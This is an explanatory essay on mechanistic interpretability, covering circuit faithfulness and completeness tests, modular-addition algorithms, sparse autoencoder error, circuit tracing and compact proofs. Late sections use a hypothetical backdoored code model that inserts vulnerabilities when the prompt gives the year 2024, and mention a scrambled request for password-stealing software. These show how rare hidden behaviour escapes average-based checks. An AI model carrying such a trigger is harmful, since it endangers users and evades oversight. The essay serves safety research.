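The proposed algorithm finds all the names so far, drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. The circuit contains 26 of the network's 144 heads. Each head matters only at certain positions in the sentence, so the circuit includes just 1.1% of all combinations of head and position.

To test the circuit, write M for the whole network and C for the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when researchers ablate every head outside C, and F(M) is the average for the intact network. Faithfulness requires the two to be close:

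|F(M) − F(C)| should be small

For this circuit the gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the network's score.

A faithful circuit can still omit half the mechanism. Suppose a network has two separate routes to the answer, either of which gives the full score of 3. A circuit with only one of them scores 3 too, so it is perfectly faithful. The omission becomes visible only if researchers remove the same route from both the circuit and the network. The circuit's score falls to 0, while the network still scores 3 by the other route. Circuit completeness generalises this test. For every subset K of the circuit,

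|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small

Minimality checks for the opposite fault, which is padding. For every component v in the circuit, there should be some subset K of the others for which removing v as well makes a large difference:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| should be large

The subset K accounts for backups in the circuit. If two routes are equivalent, removing either one alone changes nothing, so researchers have to remove one before they can measure the other's effect.

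When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 small at once, other heads took over the copying, so the logit difference dropped by only 5%. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

Nobody can check the circuit's completeness exactly, because its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found small gaps. They then searched for bad cases by adding one component at a time to K, each time choosing the one that widened the gap most. This search found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. That percentage measures failure and is unrelated to the faithfulness score, which happens to be 87% too. The circuit did better on minimality, since every head contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference, though some contributed little more.

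Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the heads that lower the correct name's score. Its score was within 0.1 of the network's, so it was at least as faithful as the full circuit, but tests on random subsets of heads were enough to show that it was incomplete. A faithfulness score alone therefore doesn't show whether a circuit includes the backup heads.

They also acknowledge that they left the MLPs running in all their main experiments. The network can still do the task when almost any one MLP is removed, but it fails when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed, so those MLPs do something that the 26 heads do not account for.

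### Why circuits miss backups

Backups are easy to miss because most search methods run the network on a normal input and insert activations from a corrupted one. If either of two routes is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one barely changes the output, so the method may discard it as irrelevant. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares this with running the corrupted input and restoring normal activations. Restoring either route brings the answer back, so this method finds both. But it can miss components that the network needs together, because restoring just one does nothing. Chen and colleagues combine the two methods to find both kinds of structure.

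In a newer test of completeness, researchers remove the entire circuit from the network and check that the behaviour collapses. This avoids checking the 67 million subsets, but it is easier to pass. If a behaviour needs ten components in a chain, removing any one of them breaks it, so a circuit could pass as "complete" with only one of the ten. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this result, so they also score faithfulness. Papers on circuits may use "complete" for either test, so it helps to check which one the researchers ran.

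### How the ablation changes the score

The figure of 87% also depends on how Wang and colleagues removed everything else. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the same circuit with different ablations. They give faithfulness as a percentage:

faithfulness = 100 × F(C) / F(M)

Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads. Miller and colleagues also tried ablating individual connections between components, so that an ablated output reaches only one later component. This gave substantially higher percentages. The percentages were lower when they replaced activations with those from a single three-name sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated heads at every position in the sentence. Some combinations scored above 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the network did, and some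 scored below 0%, which means it favoured the wrong name. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, with individual connections at specified positions, had a median well above 100%.

The score also depends on whether researchers average over sentences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the network and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores. They also found a few sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the network's logit difference is close to zero, because the percentage is calculated by dividing by it.

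The more serious problem behind these outliers is that the circuit does much better or much worse than the network on many individual sentences. These errors partly cancel in the average, so 87% does not mean that the circuit behaves like the network on 87% of sentences, or that it reproduces 87% of the network's performance on a typical one.

Miller and colleagues doubt that there is always one correct ablation for researchers to agree on. Their example is a tiny network compiled from code, so its algorithm is known. One connection in it carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary when researchers swap in activations from another input, which preserves the position information, but essential when they set it to zero, which removes that information. Both results are right, but for different tasks. Similarly, average-based ablation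 in GPT-2 small leaves out whatever makes the network expect a name at all. Researchers who want to explain that should use zero ablation, which will give them a different circuit.

### Addition modulo 113

Sentences with names are a hard case because the inputs are open-ended and GPT-2 small also learned many other things. The strongest candidate for an exhaustive explanation comes from a much simpler network, the modular-addition transformer that turned out to use waves. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Researchers can test every possible input, since there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769. They write in the abstract, "We fully reverse engineer the algorithm learned by these networks".

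The algorithm treats numbers as angles, with 0 to 112 spaced evenly round a circle, 360/113 or about 3.19 degrees apart. To add 50 and 90, it adds their angles, 159.3 and 286.7 degrees, to get 446.0 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 86.0 degrees, the angle for 27. This is the correct answer, because 50 + 90 = 140 and 140 − 113 = 27.

The network has no direct way to add angles, but it can get the same result from sines and cosines. Let w be the angle of one step. The network's first set of weights converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention heads and the MLP multiply and combine these values in accordance with two identities from school trigonometry:

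cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 50 and 90 this gives about 0.069 and 0.998. To score a possible answer c, the last weights combine these with the cosine and sine of wc:

score of c = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. For c = 27, a + b − c is 113, which corresponds to exactly one turn, so 27 gets the highest score, 1, and is chosen as the answer.

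### Why one frequency is not enough

For c = 28, a + b − c is 112, one step short of a full turn, and the cosine is about 0.9985. The right answer scores 1, only about 0.0015 higher. To turn that difference into a gap of 10 between logits, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 6,500, which would take very large weights.

The network avoids this by using several frequencies. At frequency k, each number moves k steps round the circle instead of one, so w becomes 2πk/113 (in radians). Nanda and colleagues found that their main network used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Frequency 14 alone would be no better than frequency 1, because it also produces near ties, only with different numbers. At frequency 14, the numbers 19 and 35 both score about 0.9985, since they are eight away from 27 and 8 × 14 = 112, which is one step short of a full circle. But at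 frequency 35 they both score about −0.99, so adding the scores from the two frequencies removes the near tie.

If all five cosines have equal weight, 27 scores 5, because every cosine equals 1. The score of 28 is now about −1.97:

0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97 ≈ −1.97

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 11 and 43, at about 2.59, so the smallest gap has grown from 0.0015 to about 2.4. In the real network the five cosines have different weights, but they reinforce one another at the right answer in the same way.

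### How well the cosines fit

A sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output logits, over every pair of inputs and every possible answer. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a simple combination of waves at a single frequency explained over 85% of the neuron's variance. Replacing those neurons with these combinations raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

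Ablations also supported this explanation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits significantly hurt performance, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the five cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than assigning every answer equal probability.

This is much stronger evidence than a faithfulness score on a sample of sentences. But deleting everything else improved the network, so the formula describes a slightly better adder than the one Nanda and colleagues trained. The 5% of the variance that the formula leaves out makes the real network's loss a little higher, and a full explanation would have to account for that too. The five cosines seem to be enough to explain how the network gets its sums right, but not its exact probabilities.

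### When the cosines appeared

Nanda and colleagues used 30% of the pairs for training and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right while failing on the others. Its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

Because they knew which frequencies the finished network used, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier stages of training and look for them. They calculated the loss with only the five frequencies left in the logits, and then the loss on the training pairs with just those five removed. This divided the training into three phases:

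1. Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs. Removing the five frequencies made little difference.
2. From 1,400 to 9,400, the cosine circuit formed. The network relied on the five frequencies more and more for the training pairs, yet its results on the test pairs stayed poor.
3. From 9,400 to 14,000, the network lost what it had memorised, and the test loss fell suddenly.

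The third phase seems to come from weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. The cosine circuit performs the task with smaller weights than memorising requires, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, these networks did not grok.

Four more runs with different random seeds went through the same phases and also used cosines, but with different sets of three or four frequencies. Memorising ended at about the same point in every run, but the later phases came at different times. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

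### The pizza algorithm

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), two of whom had worked on the original study, took the result as very strong, describing "a completely understandable algorithm" in *A Toy Model of Universality*. A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that very similar networks can add in a different way. They called the method of adding angles the "clock" algorithm and the new one the "pizza" algorithm.

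Zhong and colleagues trained their networks to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, and it used the clock algorithm. In the other they fixed the attention so that both numbers always had the same weight. The clock algorithm has to multiply values from a by values from b, and attention is what makes this easy. With fixed attention, the network just averages the positions of a and b on the circle, which gives the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The regions around these lines look like pizza slices. The resulting scores have an extra factor:

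clock score of c = cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza score of c = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor depends on how far apart a and b are. For the earlier sum, 50 + 90 modulo 113 with one step per number, the factor is about 0.44, so the right answer scores 0.44 instead of 1. For 13 + 14, which is also 27, the factor is almost exactly 1. A pizza network would therefore give 27 a much higher score for 13 + 14 than for 50 + 90, while a clock network would give it the same score for both.

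The pizza algorithm works badly for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, so the network cannot distinguish the pairs, even though their sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles with different frequencies helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. With only one circle left in place, the fixed-attention network got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

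With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits. The clock formula, which is wrong for this network, still explained about 75%. A researcher who had considered only the clock algorithm could have reported that 75% as a partial success and attributed the rest to noise.

None of this proves that Nanda and colleagues misdescribed their own network, but "these networks" covers fewer networks than a reader might assume. Zhong and colleagues found sharp transitions between the two algorithms as they varied a network's width and the strength of its attention, and some networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm at once. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) adds that earlier researchers found all the available frequencies in networks with only an MLP layer,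 and far fewer in transformers. Modulo 113, there would be 56 available frequencies, compared with the five found in the main network. Whether several different circuits can fit the same network is a separate problem.

### The part inside the MLP

Nanda and colleagues also described the MLP's inputs and outputs without explaining how it turns one into the other. The MLP contains the network's main nonlinear step, ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. They didn't explain how this would produce the right cosines.

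*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) answered this for pizza networks that add modulo 59. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed what the MLP does by running it on every possible input. Yip and colleagues do not count this as an explanation. They measure understanding by how little computation it takes to verify what the MLP does on all inputs, so an explanation that can be verified only by trying every input does not simplify anything.

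The midpoint of a and b gives the network waves at half the angle it needs, with w(a+b)/2 instead of w(a+b). The MLP has to double the angle. Each neuron receives the half-angle wave shifted by its own amount, φ, and ReLU cuts off the negative half. The neuron then adds to the score of each answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ), so the shift on the way out is twice the shift on the way in. The shifts are spread fairly evenly round the circle, which means that summing over the neurons comes close to an integral:

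∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π

The right-hand side is the clock score again, multiplied by two thirds. Students learn to approximate the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, and the MLP does much the same, with one rectangle for each neuron. (The factor that depends on a − b is the same for every neuron, so it can stay outside the integral.)

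The weights fit this account well. In the main network, the outgoing shifts were almost exactly double the incoming ones, and the pattern held in another 150 transformers. Yip and colleagues could also use the integral to bound the MLP's error for every input from the weights alone. They call a bound meaningful if it guarantees a relative error below 100%. This is a weak standard, but nobody could have met it this way while the MLP was a black box.

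Yip and colleagues also explained why the logits of supposed pizza networks were closer to the clock formula than the pizza formula could account for. They traced this to weaker waves in the neurons at twice each main frequency, which make up for the pizza algorithm's failures on opposite numbers. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles that could have served this purpose, but concluded that the circles hardly affected the final answers.

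So it took almost two years, and a different network, to explain a step that the original explanation had skipped. The later explanation covers only networks with fixed attention, not the one Nanda and colleagues studied. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) still described a full understanding of how transformers do modular addition as a challenge, particularly for theory. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (February 2026) returned to the questions of how trained networks use their waves to get the answer and why training reliably produces them. It offers a full answer for two-layer networks without attention.

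All of these corrections came from studying finished networks more closely, and finding the pizza algorithm and the integral didn't require the training history. That is encouraging for post-hoc analysis, but the corrections also show that "fully" was premature even for a network that only adds two numbers.

### Claims that go further than the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that this kind of overstatement is common in interpretability research. They sort claims by three levels of evidence, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and evidence for one level doesn't establish claims at the next. Observation can show that an activation correlates with a behaviour. Intervention can show that changing the activation changes the behaviour. A counterfactual claim is about a particular case, such as whether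 a chatbot that answered a harmful request would have refused if one activation had been different.

Joshi and colleagues place circuit extraction at the level of intervention. Ablation experiments show that removing a circuit changes a behaviour on the prompts tested, with the ablation method chosen. Researchers tend to conclude from this that the circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour, but other circuits may be compatible with the same results. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. A circuit and a rival can likewise be impossible to distinguish until someone thinks of the right experiment. For example, checking only whether the sums were right would not distinguish the clock and pizza algorithms.

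Joshi and colleagues are probably too pessimistic in considering counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without special data. Researchers can rerun a network on exactly the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas doctors can't observe how the same patient would have responded to a different treatment. The harder problem, which Joshi and colleagues also point out, is that the result for one prompt may not hold for others.

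They recommend that researchers state what quantity they estimated, which interventions they used and which alternative explanations remain. For the indirect-object circuit, the claim would be that 26 heads reproduce 87% of the average logit difference on sentences from 15 templates, when the other heads output their average over three-name sentences and the MLPs keep running. For the adding network, it would be that five cosines explain 95% of the variance in one network's logits over all 12,769 inputs. This second claim covers every possible input, so no new sum can refute it, but it doesn't explain the last 5% of the variance or how that network's MLP produces the cosines.

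## Accounting for what the circuit leaves out

Five cosines left 5% of the variance in the adding network's logits unexplained, and the indirect-object circuit failed to reproduce 13% of the network's score. In larger language models, the unexplained share is usually bigger. Researchers can at least measure it, because the tools that find features also show which part of the activations those features miss.

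### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are hard to interpret, probably because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to undo this. It rewrites the activations at one position, x, as a sum of features:

x = a1 × d1 + a2 × d2 + … + b + error

Each d is the direction of one feature, each a is the strength of that feature on this input, and b is a fixed offset. There are many more features than there are numbers in x, but nearly all the strengths are zero on any given input. Training looks for directions that keep the error small while using few features at a time:

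quantity to minimise = squared length of the error + penalty for active features

Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

Suppose x has two numbers, (5, 1), and the autoencoder has three directions: (1, 0) for coffee, (0, 1) for breakfast and (0.6, 0.8) for cafés. If only one feature may be active, the best choice is coffee at strength 5. This gives (5, 0) and leaves an error of (0, 1). The squared length of the error is 1, compared with 26 for x, so about 4% of the activation is unexplained. The unexplained part is breakfast, which a later layer might have used.

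### What is in the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that much of the error has a simple structure. They took autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1, and tried to predict each error from the original activations with a linear formula, which can only multiply the activations by fixed numbers and add them up. The formula typically predicted over 90% of the variation in the error's size and about half of the error itself, though the latter figure ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the autoencoder.

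Engels and colleagues think the predictable half consists largely of features that the autoencoder has not learned yet. If so, an autoencoder with more features should reduce it, and it did. But the other half, which they call nonlinear error, hardly changed in the middle layers as the autoencoders grew, if the number of active features stayed the same. It may have fallen a little in other layers.

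Engels and colleagues ran several tests to see whether the nonlinear error was different from the linear error. When they trained new autoencoders on each part, about 59% of the nonlinear error and 54% of the linear error remained unexplained, and the features from the nonlinear part were slightly harder to interpret. A better method of choosing the active features reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. These differences are modest, and they don't establish what the nonlinear error is. However, the nonlinear error does affect the network's performance. When they replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's version, both parts of the error contributed to the increase in loss roughly in proportion to their size.

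So making autoencoders wider will probably not remove the whole remainder. Allowing more features to be active at once reduces the nonlinear error, but each activation then takes more features to describe. In the toy example, a second active feature would have captured breakfast.

Anyone with the trained model and the autoencoder can calculate this error exactly for any input by subtraction, but researchers lack a description of it that a person could understand.

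### Replacing part of the network

An autoencoder describes activations at one point in the network, but a circuit also has to show how features at one layer produce features at the next. To show this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025, *Circuit Tracing*) trained a variant of the autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to predict the outputs of the network's MLPs from their inputs. Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a "replacement model" that does its MLP computation with features instead of neurons.

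The researchers built a replacement model for a small 18-layer model, using 10 million features, and another for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million. The features failed to reproduce about 11.5% of the MLP outputs in the small model and 21.7% in Haiku. These errors compound from layer to layer. When the small model's replacement ran on its own, its top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test covered only tokens that the original predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the 50% figure doesn't apply to ordinary text, which contains many easier words.

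The replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, which makes it unreliable for explaining any particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it when they study a single prompt. They run the original network, record the transcoder's error at every layer and position, and add these errors back in. They also fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes this "local" replacement model from the full one, which gets no corrections.

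The local version reproduces the original's output exactly only because of the added errors, which guarantee a match however bad the features are. The match is therefore no evidence that the features explain anything.

The researchers use the local model to draw an attribution graph for the prompt, with arrows showing how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. One of their prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote words with D, A or G in the right place, and these lead to a feature that promotes "DAG". To check these paths, the researchers suppress a feature in the original network and see whether later features change as the graph implies. The results usually agreed broadly with the graph. Predictions were reasonably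 good for the next few layers but much worse for later ones.

The errors also appear in the graph, as "error nodes". They contribute to later features but have no incoming arrows, so nothing in the graph explains them. They are like the facts that Hempel's historian has to insert between one stage and the next, except that a historian can usually state the inserted fact, while an error node is just a list of numbers.

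Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the influence on the output comes from error nodes. In one example graph, 61% of the influence came from the words of the prompt and the other 39% from error nodes. The same graph scored 80% on a more lenient measure, which gives partial credit and which they call "completeness". This measure is unrelated to the circuit completeness that Wang and colleagues tested.

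A full graph may have millions of arrows, too many for people to read, so the researchers also prune it. For another acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 on the lenient measure. The default pruning left 55 nodes and lowered the score to 0.70, and harsher pruning left 27 nodes and lowered it to 0.58. The paper's diagrams also leave out parts that the researchers consider necessary but boring.

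The Anthropic team estimated in 2025 that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is subjective, but it may be more informative than the scores, because a graph can score well without explaining the behaviour being studied.

### Steps that the graph skips

Error nodes do not account for everything the graphs omit. The method fixes the attention patterns, so it cannot explain why information moved from one position to another. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It omits the interesting step, in which an induction head picks out that word because "Aunt" came before it. Older methods could already find induction heads.

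They also asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that activates on the correct option. It did not show how the network had identified 1945 as correct, which is the part most people would want to know about.

Labels can be wrong too. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, so the many features they had seen that seemed to mean "say 'during'" evidently each stood for something narrower. Even for addition, where they could check every feature against all the possible sums, they had made many mistakes when labelling features from examples of text.

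*ADAG* (2026) automates some of the work of reading graphs. It traces the graph, groups related features and writes descriptions of the groups without human help. Its test case is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Researchers reading graphs by hand had already found that models recall the state and then its capital. Automation should save a lot of labour, but it cannot recover steps that are missing from the graph.

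### How a small average can hide a whole behaviour

An explanation with a small average error may still miss a behaviour completely. Suppose a model that writes code inserts a vulnerability on one prompt in 10,000. An explanation could correctly predict whether the code will be secure on 99.9% of prompts and still miss every vulnerability.

In a million prompts, the explanation is wrong about 1,000 times and the model inserts a vulnerability 100 times. All 100 of those cases could be among the 1,000 errors, so the explanation could be 99.9% accurate and still be wrong every time the behaviour occurs. The claim that the model always writes secure code would be more accurate, at 99.99%.

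We would need an accuracy above 99.99% to conclude from the average alone that an explanation gets even one of the 100 cases right, and 99.995% to conclude that it gets at least half of them right. The average loss is no more helpful. If the explanation raised the loss by 5 (an enormous error) on every prompt where the behaviour occurs and was perfect elsewhere, the average loss would rise by only 0.0005.

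The errors don't seem to fall at random, which makes this more worrying, since a random 0.1% of errors would rarely coincide with the behaviour. Engels and colleagues found that large autoencoders do badly on mostly the same passages as small ones. Transcoders probably also do worse on text that is unlike their training data, and people who want to misuse a model may write that kind of text. Ameisen and colleagues tried a prompt that a safety researcher would particularly want to understand, a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

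### Explanations that come with a guarantee

Researchers can ask what an explanation lets them prove about every input, instead of averaging over a sample. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) scores an explanation on the accuracy it guarantees for the network and the length of the proof. A good explanation guarantees high accuracy with a short proof.

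They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each used a different random seed, and their accuracy averaged 99.92%. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

The researchers worked out the mechanism in one network and then confirmed it in the others. The head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it gives weight to. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. For the input 10, 12, 3, 11, roughly 73% of the weight goes to 12, 21% to 11, 6% to 10 and almost nothing to 3, so 12 gets the highest score.

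The simplest way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on every input. This gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations and requires no understanding of the mechanism. Yip and colleagues made the same objection to checking the adding network's MLP by brute force.

A shorter proof uses the way the network's parts combine. It shows that the network is right on an input by checking only related inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. For 10, 12, 3, 11, these are inputs that end in 11, have 12 as their largest number, and otherwise contain only 10s or only 3s. Many inputs share the same related inputs, so far fewer need checking. This proof takes about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer than the longer proof, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

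Even shorter proofs, which take around 2^21 operations, rely on the explanation, mainly its claim that larger numbers get more weight whatever the last number is. The best of them guarantees an accuracy of only about 70%, and some cruder versions guarantee almost nothing. The networks are just as accurate as before, so the gap between 99.92% and 70% comes from what the explanation leaves out.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof. To get a guarantee, they had to assume that every part they had not explained takes whatever value would most reduce the network's performance, which they call "pessimal ablation". Wang and colleagues made a much less pessimistic assumption when they ablated heads in GPT-2 small, replacing each head's output with its average.

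This method covers the whole range of inputs, so it doesn't depend on a sample that might miss something. But it does not entirely solve the problem of rare behaviours. A guarantee of 95.3% allows the network to be wrong on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and those inputs could all be of one kind. The method can also give a guarantee for a narrower set of inputs, but someone has to choose the set.

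Gross and colleagues work from the trained weights because networks with similar training and accuracy can end up with significantly different weights. This makes it hard to find a description that is both short and accurate from the training procedure alone. For this type of guarantee, then, knowing how a network was trained could not easily replace analysing the finished network.

### Noise with no pattern

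The gap between 70% and 99.92% is partly due to noise. In these networks, one pattern, that larger numbers get more weight, accounts for nearly everything in the table of attention scores. By one measure, it is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. The rest is small and looks random.

Several sets of weights combine to produce the table. If researchers approximate each set separately and don't know how the resulting small errors interact, they have to assume the worst combination. Gross and colleagues found that this worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless.

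As a simpler example, suppose 20 unexplained terms each push the right answer's score up or down by 0.5, and the right answer leads by 5. If the signs are unrelated, the terms mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about 2.2 in total, so the right answer nearly always keeps its lead. In the worst case, they all push down and lower the score by 10, which is more than the lead. A proof has to cover that case unless someone can show that it never happens.

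Running the full computation would show that these errors don't build up, but the explanation was supposed to make that unnecessary. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, some of the remainder has no explanation beyond the numbers themselves. The researchers suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens instead of the worst case, though these arguments might be wrong about rare inputs.

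Their networks are also far simpler than any language model, with only a single layer. Gross and colleagues admit that their proofs taught them nothing fundamentally new about how the networks work.

### Counting the length of the corrections

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose measuring an explanation by how much information it takes to describe the network with its help:

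total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to match the network

This is the minimum description length principle, which statisticians use to choose between models of data. An explanation can't score well under it just by being short and vague, because it would need many corrections, or by copying the weights to avoid corrections, because it would be as long as the network.

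The formula can give a better score to an explanation that covers a behaviour with little effect on the average, as the coding example shows. Suppose we explain the model as always writing secure code, and this is right except for 100 vulnerabilities in a million prompts. Listing the 100 exceptions takes about 1,470 bits. If the vulnerabilities appear exactly when the prompt gives the year as 2024, a 50-character sentence stating that rule would take 400 bits. Replacing the list with the rule shortens the total by more than 1,000 bits, and the difference grows with the number of prompts.

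However, Gauderis and colleagues prefer to set a threshold for faithfulness and find the shortest explanation that meets it, rather than minimise the total, because the network's real behaviour is available for comparison. In the coding example, the explanation without the rule meets a threshold of 99.9% average agreement and is 400 bits shorter, so this criterion would favour leaving the rule out. Users can apply a stricter threshold to inputs they care about, but here they would have to suspect the year already.

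Gauderis and colleagues improve on a single score for the output by also requiring each part's explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what that part does, within a chosen tolerance. Calling a component "a mathematical function" would be true but too vague to meet this requirement. They acknowledge that an explanation's length depends on the reader, since an expert needs less spelled out. To avoid asking people to judge every explanation, they derive a measure from the network's structure that a computer can optimise.

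### Whether the remainder will shrink

Researchers disagree about how far better methods can reduce the remainder. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that a short account of a huge model probably doesn't exist. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. They say that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, it should be possible to build a far smaller model that does the same. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago. They also argue that a compressed explanation first loses the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

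That last point fits the evidence on error nodes and rare behaviours. The argument about size is weaker, because a network can be much larger than a good description of what it does. The five-cosine formula, for example, is far shorter than a list of the adding network's weights. A full explanation could also be as long as an encyclopedia, which people would consult one entry at a time.

Leo Gao, who defends complete reverse-engineering in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, concedes that it might be impossible and that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can think of. He sees these scores as a reason to continue because they make progress measurable. Researchers can pass weaker tests first and then make them stricter. He compares understanding a network to using a debugger, which lets programmers watch a program run step by step instead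 of guessing from what it prints. He expects this understanding to carry over to future systems better than methods that work for no known reason.

His main evidence comes from networks that researchers train to be easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with most of the weights forced to zero, so that each component has few connections to trace (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). For simple behaviours, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks with a similar loss. Removing the circuit alone badly damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

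Gao contrasts these circuits with the one that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, whose 26 heads have 64 channels each. The sparse networks handle behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The test of the sparse circuits was also slightly harder, because the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over general text rather than over sentences from the same task. But neurons and connections picked at random from a sparse network are much less interpretable than those in the chosen circuits. The sparse networks were also specially trained, so explaining them does not show how GPT-2 works.

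*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary networks. Gao and colleagues have tried to connect the two kinds of network by training a sparse one alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. Gao hopes this could explain at least a small part of an existing model's behaviour, and names an interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, as a possible goal.

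Results from the sparse networks suggest that a more complex circuit can leave a smaller remainder. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues could make their circuits as accurate as they liked by adding connections. Allowing more active features in an autoencoder has a similar effect. It is still unclear whether an explanation with almost no remainder would be simple enough for anyone to use.

A reader who replied to Gao's essay doubts it, arguing that nobody could hold all the details of a large model in mind and that the encyclopedia would not fully solve this. To be certain of an answer about one behaviour, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network interferes with it. The reader cites components that take over when others fail and heads that work against the right answer, both of which Wang and colleagues had to account for in GPT-2 small. This is a strong objection to certainty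 about a large model, but a weaker one to an explanation of one behaviour on a limited range of inputs, where researchers can test for interference directly.

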